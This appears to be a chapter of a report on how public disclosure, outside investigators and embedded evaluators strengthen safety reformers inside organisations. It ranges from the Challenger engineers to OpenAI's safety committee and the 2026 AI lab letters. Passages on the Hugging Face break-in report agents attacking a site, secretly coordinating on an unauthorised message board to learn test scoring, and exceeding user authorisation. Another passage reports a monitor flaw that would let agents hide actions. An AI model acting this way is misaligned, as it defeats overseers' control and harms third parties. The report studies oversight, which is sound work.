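The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 allows a closer comparison, because two critics of the same decision at the same company fared very differently. The company, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Allan McDonald directed its booster project. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer who specialised in the boosters' joints, where rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed seal could cost lives.

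The night before the launch, Boisjoly and other engineers argued in a conference call that the O-rings might not seal in the unusually cold weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so an executive in Utah signed it. Seven astronauts died when a joint failed.

NASA's first account to the presidential commission on the Challenger accident left out Thiokol's original advice against launching. McDonald spoke up at a closed session to correct it. He and Boisjoly then testified, and Boisjoly handed over documents. Thiokol responded by moving McDonald out of his job and keeping Boisjoly away from NASA. In April 1986, disclosure appeared to have harmed both men.

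The commission learned of the reassignments and publicly rebuked the company. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, proposed barring Thiokol from new NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers. Thiokol soon put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. The shuttle flew again with the new design in September 1988, and McDonald stayed with the company until 2001. Boisjoly also received a formal role in the redesign, but he said managers shut him out of the work. He went on sick leave in summer 1986, did not return, and later lectured on engineering ethics.

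Rank probably explains part of the difference. McDonald had run the booster project before the accident, so Thiokol could restore and expand authority that people already recognised. NASA also needed someone to lead the redesign whom investigators would trust, and few credentials could have been better than his refusal to sign. Boisjoly had no comparable post to return to, and his influence had depended on colleagues respecting his technical judgement and sharing what they knew with him.

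Congress could make Thiokol give Boisjoly a title but could not make his colleagues work with him. Some blamed him for endangering their jobs, in a part of Utah where Thiokol was a major employer. The commission heard him and Congress gave him some protection, but he lost access to information and the support of his colleagues.

Health and temperament complicate the comparison between Boisjoly and McDonald. Boisjoly suffered badly after the accident and might have left even if Thiokol had treated him well. McDonald also met hostility at work, but he was determined to stay and repair the boosters. Two people are too few to separate these causes. The order of events is more informative, because McDonald gained authority only after outsiders had threatened the company over its treatment of witnesses. Thiokol already had toredesign the seals because their faults had been exposed, but the threat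 to its contracts gave it a reason to let a critic do the work.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest case of a frontier developer creating a body after public criticism that later gained the power to stop releases. OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024, six days after Vox's second story about the company's exit agreements. It had also just dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI and whose two leaders had left (Fortune, 2024). The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the criticism, but the announcement referred instead to the start of training on its next major model, so an internal plan may have played a part.

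The committee has changed a good deal since then:

| Date | Membership | Strongest power described |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees | Making recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Four directors, without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter | Delaying a release, together with the full board |
| October 2025 | A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, with a chair who stays off the company's own board | Halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it |

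The original body was advisory and had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its staff members included the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, along with the chief scientist (OpenAI, 2024). They had access to the relevant evidence, and membership meant that directors heard from them regularly. But they were already senior managers, and the company did not appoint any of the employees who had just criticised it publicly. Altman also had a seat, so the executive responsible for launches was helping to judge their safety.

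OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) presented the September changes as the result of the committee's own review. Fortune (2024) described the committee as going from making recommendations to being able to delay launches. Kolter, the new chair, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

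The same change removed the employees from the committee, so internal reformers lost their seats on a body that could now act on their warnings. Company leaders would now brief the committee on safety evaluations, and representatives of the safety and security teams would have "regular engagement" with it. A committee without employees can judge their work more independently and is less exposed to pressure from their bosses, but it hears about many problems only if executives or staff choose to raise them.

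The legal basis for the committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and entitled its chair to attend the company's board meetings. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The agreement described the power to halt a release as one the committee already had. Kolter agreed that the committee was largely keeping its existing authority, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The main gain was that the power became harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material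 change.

This resembles the Challenger case in that officials could insist on terms because the company needed something from them. Public criticism of the restructuring probably made the officials more demanding, but the terms were not a direct response to a scandal.

A veto may be no better than advice if nobody uses it. In the 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

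This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve executives' decisions. But Kolter did not name the models or explain the committee's reasons, so it is unclear whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether employees' warnings prompted them. The second question matters more for internal reformers, because a committee that delays a model after its own members spot a gap in the data improves safety without giving staff any more influence.

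The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a possible gap in the committee's reach. Its best-defined power concerns releases, but OpenAI's agents carried out the attack while the company was testing unreleased models. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's finding that on June 27 staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have looked into the tests, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it in time. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support oversight of the company.

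The clearest public example of OpenAI holding back a model for safety reasons came on September 28, 2026, when the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). If Beaumont is right, the researchers' concerns changed a release date. However, OpenAI's explanation came from Jain rather than from Kolter's committee, and the company was already under heavy pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face and visited government websites without authorisation. A company under such pressure may listen to its researchers for as long as the pressure lasts, even if their formal authority has not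 changed.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The team's head had sat on the original committee. The reassignment does not necessarily mean that less of this work gets done. But part-time directors depend on employees to find problems and describe them candidly, so a strong veto is less useful to them if the teams that supply the evidence lose their standing.

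A later appointment comes closer to the pattern of a crisis bringing a reformer to power. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded his own research organisation and later worked on AI safety in government. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work.

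The July attack may have made someone with Christiano's record more attractive, but OpenAI also had a deadline to meet. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company had agreed that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. At the time of Not For Private Gain's September report, only Kolter met that condition. Christiano also resembles Murphy in New York more than Serpico, since he had left years before the crisis and came back with authority. Employees who had stayed at OpenAI and argued for safety gained a knowledgeable person to appeal to, but none of them got the board seat.

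## How outside allies strengthen people who stay inside

Most employees who want safer practices have no committee seat or veto, but some get help from outside the company. Disclosure makes this help more likely because outsiders have to know about a cause before they can support it.

An outside investigator can confirm a reformer's claim after managers have dismissed it as a grudge, and an outside specialist can supply arguments or tests that the reformer's own team lacks. A critic with more drastic demands can make the reformer's request look moderate. An organisation with a standing right to enter the company can keep asking for evidence after the public has lost interest.

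### Confirmation from an outside investigator

In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, said its members could ethically help with national security interrogations. It relied on a task force in which six of the nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the other three, came to believe that officials had steered the result, and said so publicly in 2007.

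Arrigo and other dissident members, including Stephen Soldz and Steven Reisner, campaigned against the policy for years. In a 2008 referendum, 59% of voting members voted to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent human rights body. The association's leaders did little to carry out the result and rejected the dissidents' claim that the APA had colluded with the government.

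In October 2014 the journalist James Risen published *Pay Any Price*, a book about the war on terror. Risen had obtained the emails of a dead researcher with ties to the CIA, which showed that officials of the American Psychological Association (APA) were in close contact with intelligence and military psychologists while it was shaping its ethics policy. The APA denied the accusation, but the next month its board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His report, which became public in July 2015, concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethics rules too loose to restrict interrogators.

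The dissidents' position improved within weeks. The board invited Soldz and Reisner to discuss the findings before the report came out, and several senior officials soon left. In August the APA's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

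Hoffman's main conclusion was close to what the dissidents had been saying. But he had read internal emails they had never seen, and the board had chosen him, so its members could hardly call him a partisan. The dissidents had already won over most voting members in 2008, yet the practice did not change. This suggests they were held back more by a lack of proof their leaders would accept than by a lack of support among colleagues.

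Other events may have contributed. The US Senate published a summary of its report on CIA torture in December 2014, between Risen's book and Hoffman's report. Several of the people Hoffman criticised dispute his findings and sued for defamation in 2017. The dissidents were also safer than most internal reformers because they were members of the APA rather than employees, so it could not dismiss them.

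### Protest and the balance of opinion inside a firm

Outside critics can influence a company's internal debates without investigating anything. *From Streets to Suites*, by Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas (2009), compares how a broad protest movement against genetic engineering affected six German pharmaceutical firms' decisions about bringing biotechnology products to market in the 1980s. The protests weakened the technology's champions inside the firms, set off internal conflicts and made investment look riskier. The size of the effect varied with each firm's internal politics.

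This is encouraging for AI reformers because the movement helped insiders who doubted the technology, even though it had no formal role in any of the firms. But those doubters were not necessarily right. Hoechst, one of Germany's largest chemical and drug companies, applied in 1984 to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria but did not begin production until 1998. American regulators had approved such insulin in 1982, and it became a standard treatment. An outside movement strengthens whichever employees share its view, so it improves safety only if its view of the danger is roughly correct.

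Outside pressure can also lead firms to create structures that make them more receptive to later critics. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists targeted repeatedly were more likely to adopt devices for managing social issues, such as a board committee or a regular public report on social responsibility. They did so mainly to defend themselves, but firms that had adopted these devices later became more receptive to activists, judging by how they treated new shareholder proposals on social issues.

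McDonnell and colleagues argue that this happens because the devices give independent monitors more power and make the firm easier to hold to account, even if the firm wanted only better publicity. Symbolic compliance may therefore be more useful than it looks. A committee that changes nothing in its first year still gives a reformer someone to write to, and a published commitment gives outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct. However, the study measured how firms treated outsiders and did not follow their employees. Firms that were already becoming more open may also have been more willing to set up committees.

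### Critics who make the reformer look moderate

An employee who asks for more testing time may seem obstructive to colleagues who want to launch immediately, but mild next to a protester who wants the company closed. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme faction on its moderate one a radical flank effect. The effect could in principle also hurt the moderates, since extremists might discredit everyone who shares their cause.

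*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose aims and methods were more or less radical depending on the version. The description of the moderate group was the same in every version.

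In experiments, participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. A radical agenda did not have this effect. The contrast with radical tactics made the moderates look less radical, which led participants to identify with them more. Similarly, the sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as militant groups became prominent.

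The finding about tactics limits what AI reformers can expect, because many of the industry's harshest critics make drastic demands by lawful means. Jacob Coxon's public warning about extinction was alarming, but resigning is not a radical tactic in the sense used in the experiments. His warning may have helped his former colleagues by drawing attention to the danger rather than by making them look moderate.

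The participants were also strangers to both groups and had no reason to suspect the moderates of helping the radicals, but executives often do have such a reason. If a safety researcher is friendly with the company's fiercest critic, managers may decide that the two are working together and see the researcher as more extreme.

### The same outside pressure in two hospitals

Even strong outside pressure may achieve little if the reformers inside cannot organise. Katherine Kellogg (2009) spent 15 months observing surgeons in training at two American hospitals for *Operating Room*. In 2003 the national body that accredits medical training had limited trainees to working 80 hours a week. Both hospitals had to comply, and their top managers supported the change. They planned for interns, the most junior trainees, to hand unfinished work to a night team instead of staying late.

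At two hospitals, interns and some of their seniors wanted interns to be able to hand over work instead of working long hours. Other senior trainees and surgeons resisted because they regarded long hours as part of becoming a surgeon. An intern who tried to hand over work therefore had to defy someone with power over the intern's career. The new practice took hold at one hospital and failed at the other.

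Kellogg attributes the difference to what she calls relational spaces, which only the successful hospital had. Reformers there could meet face to face during the working day without the defenders of the old system, and the meetings included people from every rank whose cooperation the handovers required. Interns learned which seniors would back them, and the group could agree on what to do when somebody refused. Interns at the other hospital had no such meetings and faced the same resistance with much less support.

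Two hospitals may differ in ways an observer misses, and Kellogg studied whether the practice changed, not whether patients became safer. Still, the hospitals she compared faced roughly the same outside rule and had roughly the same support from top managers, and few studies of reform hold both constant.

Safety staff at an AI company may find it hard to meet out of senior leaders' sight. The Wall Street Journal reports that Mikita Balesni circulated a proposal about hidden reasoning in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The channel brought together people of different ranks and gave Balesni a hearing. But because the chief scientist could see the discussion, junior staff could not use it to find out privately who would support them.

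### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The proposal that Balesni circulated came from an outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. In summer 2026 Greenblatt drafted a plan for companies to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written their own version. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

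Outside expertise of this kind saves reformers some work. It can also make their request easier to accept, because a plan written for the whole industry sounds less like a complaint about their own employer.

Greenblatt also publicly called for an independent investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. When OpenAI let METR examine the incident, METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help two of its staff.

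People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak pressed for more access. Korbak got a formal role in the inquiry that followed, but its scope was narrower than he wanted.

On August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

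The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but ended up spending six. After they told the company about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They eventually worked with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could have published their complaint about the missing data, while an employee with the same complaint may have to wait for a manager to agree.

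OpenAI still set the scope of the inquiry, which covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The inquiry could therefore confirm that the agents had behaved dangerously, but not a reformer's claim that managers had responded badly. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and search training data for similar behaviour.

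OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. In return, the investigators could say whether the company had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it had not, except where the text noted it.

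METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill may give reformers weaker support than the evidence justifies.

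The report had more visible effects outside OpenAI than inside. Coxon told the Journal that the report had shocked him in the days before he resigned. It gave reformers at OpenAI an independent record of a serious failure, which managers could not attribute to one employee's pessimism. It is harder to show that the report increased their influence, because the attack itself had already alarmed the company's leaders.

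### A standing right of access

Investigators who come for six days can help reformers only with the question they came to answer, while an evaluator who stays can follow up on promises, check fixes and hear about problems before they become accidents.

AI companies had begun to give outsiders some access before the break-in. METR published its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025. In early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that included access to their most capable internal models. The events of the summer probably widened an existing practice.

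The largest change came on October 15, 2026, when Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, meaning how the company designs its models.

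Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though Anthropic chose METR and banks do not choose their examiners.

For an internal reformer, the permission to talk may matter more than the computers and office space. An employee who thinks a test is inadequate can mention it to an evaluator down the corridor in an ordinary conversation, without becoming a whistleblower. The evaluator can then examine the test and publish a finding that does not rest on the employee's word. This makes speaking up less risky and more likely to change something.

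The terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic connects the agreement to a commitment it made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The industry was by then under pressure from several directions, so the agreement can't be attributed to any single disclosure.

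Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. METR had already been reviewing such reports for a year, so these reviews do not yet show how much the new access adds.

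OpenAI began more cautiously, letting METR and Redwood each send one researcher from July 21 to August 11 to test the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the devices it lent them in the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

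OpenAI received a 61-page report on these weaknesses, and the public received a broad summary on October 22. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. A confidential report can still help a reformer who is allowed to read it, because it contains outside evidence that the monitors need work. But if managers ignore the report, outsiders may never know enough to object.

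On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

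*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which cover what employees tell evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

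A reformer can still use such a conversation to tell Apollo where to look. But if the only evidence is what the employee saw or heard in a meeting, OpenAI can keep it out of the published report. A request for confirmation may also alert managers that somebody has talked, and in a small team they could probably guess who.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. This matters to reformers because an evaluator with a fixed assignment may have no mandate to pursue a problem an employee raises outside that assignment.

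### Trade secrets and suspicions of disloyalty

Companies have reason to worry about outsiders. A rival could save months of work by learning how a competitor designs its models, and evaluators may later take jobs elsewhere. METR's list of publications also mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, but secrets can leak even from a careful evaluator. METR (2026) called it very reasonable for developers to check whether outside reports accidentally disclose sensitive intellectual property.

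Contact with outsiders can also make a loyal employee look disloyal. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who notice the overlap may decide it is safer to avoid evaluators. Evaluators would then still have formal access to staff, but would hear mostly from people with nothing critical to say.

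Korbak, one of the three, wants companies to adopt clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could largely answer both objections. If a company lists the forbidden subjects in advance and names the channels staff may use, an employee can speak freely about everything else. A manager who wants to punish the employee must then identify a rule the employee broke. The company can protect its secrets by supplying the evaluators' devices and restricting which rivals they may work for afterwards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on employee discussions, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has accepted at least the principle.

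Rules can also restrict contact so tightly that they defeat its purpose. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that OpenAI's assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees the company has approved in advance. They can ask to speak to others, but must involve management first. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and its account appears to rely on reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. If it is accurate, the rule protects approved employees from suspicion but lets managers leave their critics off the list. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which is a better safeguard.

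The conflict is hardest when a subject is both secret and dangerous. Anthropic told employees not to discuss model architecture with METR because it considers the risk of leaks high. But Balesni and his colleagues at OpenAI were worried about architecture. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an evaluator could test whether people can still follow a finished model's reasoning. But an employee could not describe a risky design to the evaluator while the company was still deciding whether to build it, which is when outside support would be most useful.

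## How disclosure shows employees that their colleagues agree

Employees who hesitate to raise a concern with an outside evaluator may be just as hesitant to raise it with one another. Suppose ten researchers meet to discuss a launch date, and eight privately think the testing period is too short. Each sees nobody object and concludes that the others are satisfied. The launch goes ahead with the apparent support of all ten, although only two wanted it.

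The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misstating what you want because you expect others to disapprove of the truth. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he argues that it sustains itself, because each person's silence makes the doubt look rarer to others. He used the idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the governments' opponents.

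A private conversation can show one researcher that another agrees. When someone makes a public statement, every researcher can see it and assume that the others have seen it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. It matters to people who will object only if they expect support, because they need to know that their colleagues agree and feel safe enough to say so.

### A company of 100 employees

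In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behavior can depend heavily on a single person. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to employees speaking up. Each employee has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak up before that employee will.

Suppose a company has 100 employees whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks before anyone else has. That leads the employee with a threshold of 1 to speak, and once those two have spoken, the employee with a threshold of 2 does too. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

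Suppose the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other thresholds stayed the same. The first employee would speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need to hear at least two people first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey of employees' willingness to speak would find the two companies almost identical, but executives would see a united staff at one and a lone malcontent at the other.

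The second company needs only one more voice. If a former employee makes the same complaint in public and employees count it, there are two voices, which is enough for the two people with thresholds of 2 to speak up. The remaining employees then follow as before.

A little algebra shows where thresholds might come from. Suppose managers punish one speaker at random, at a cost of *C* to that person, and an employee values speaking up at *b*. If *n* colleagues have already spoken, the employee joins them when

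*C* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *b*.

If *C* is ten times *b*, the employee's threshold is 9. A disclosure can raise *b*, because an objection is more likely to succeed once outsiders are paying attention. If *b* doubles, the threshold falls to 4. A dismissal can raise *C* by showing that punishment is harsher than employees had assumed. If *C* doubles and *b* stays the same, the threshold rises to 19.

A dismissal can be effective without frightening everybody. In the original company, nobody speaks if the employee with a threshold of 0 starts waiting for one other person. If instead only the employee with a threshold of 10 changes, rising to 15, ten people speak and the process stops.

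The basic model gives everyone equal influence, which is unrealistic. Granovetter also considered a version in which friends have more influence than strangers. An engineer at an AI company may similarly care more about what one respected team leader says than about fifty signatures from the sales department.

### Two experiments on learning what others think

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting people's beliefs about their peers changes their behaviour. Most of the young married men they recruited in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but most also underestimated how many of the other men agreed. Telling a random half of them how many agreed raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service to 32%, compared with 23% among the rest.

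*Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, found the opposite in Hong Kong. Before a democracy march in 2016, they told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to take part. Students who learned that more would attend than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed.

Learning that colleagues agree might make AI employees more or less willing to act, depending on what they are asked to do. Signing a letter takes little effort and becomes safer as more people sign. Employees who threaten to resign over a launch put their jobs at risk, and someone who hears that twenty colleagues will do it may leave it to them.

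### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatures and comments that day. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down.

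Staff at Google and OpenAI used similar reasoning in a February letter on military AI. They wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter followed earlier employee protests, including the campaign against Google's Project Maven.

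The July letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI division DeepMind. The estimate is based on slightly later signature counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

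Relatively few people signed the letter after it was published. Only 190 joined in the first five days, bringing the total to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. The organisers had probably collected most of the names beforehand. They had help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Collecting names before publication largely avoids the threshold problem, because nobody has to go first when hundreds of names appear together.

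Signing was also unusually safe, because both companies endorsed the letter and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Colleagues could therefore learn little from a signature about whether someone would oppose their employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or wanted to avoid public attention, but either way their colleagues could not tell whom to approach.

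The letter's careful wording also limited what employees could learn about one another. The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. One signatory at Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while another called the industry's course suicidal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either recent security failures or the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and helped attract signatures.

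Employees thus learned that many of their colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would support a particular change at their own company. A reformer who wanted two more months of testing before the next release could not assume that the signatories would help.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. When he announced his resignation on September 8, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also described something very close to preference falsification, writing that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

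Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning was therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to make Anthropic's technology look powerful and its shares valuable.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Coxon's warning differed mainly in the size of its audience. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic's employees could therefore assume that nearly all their colleagues had seen the accusation, which common knowledge requires.

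Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reported that two current employees had publicly supported parts of Coxon's account by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct that people there believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees increased with seniority. He added that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

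Hubinger and Marks confirmed what people at Anthropic believed and how much technical work remained, but this did not mean they endorsed everything Coxon had said about the company's conduct.

The episode is probably a weak test of Granovetter's model. One person spoke and two more followed, which fits the model, but Hubinger had probably needed little encouragement. In November 2025 he had published an essay arguing that alignment remained a hard and unsolved problem, and both he and Marks had signed the July letter by name. A better test would be how many employees spoke up for the first time, in public or in meetings, but nobody seems to have counted them.

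Anthropic is not known to have punished either man. This may have done more than the posts themselves to make their colleagues willing to speak up, because it showed how much an employee could say and still keep a job. Both men were senior, however, so a junior employee might reasonably expect less tolerance.

The order of events in 2026 makes it tempting to see one long chain of causes, but only some of the links have direct evidence:

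| Date | Event | Evidence of a link to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | One signatory's comment cites the Hugging Face break-in as a warning; it is unclear whether the break-in prompted the letter |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation | He said METR's August report on the break-in had shocked him |
| By September 9 | Hubinger and Marks support some of his claims | Both were responding to his posts |
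| September 12 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | It came four days after Coxon's posts; their influence is uncertain |
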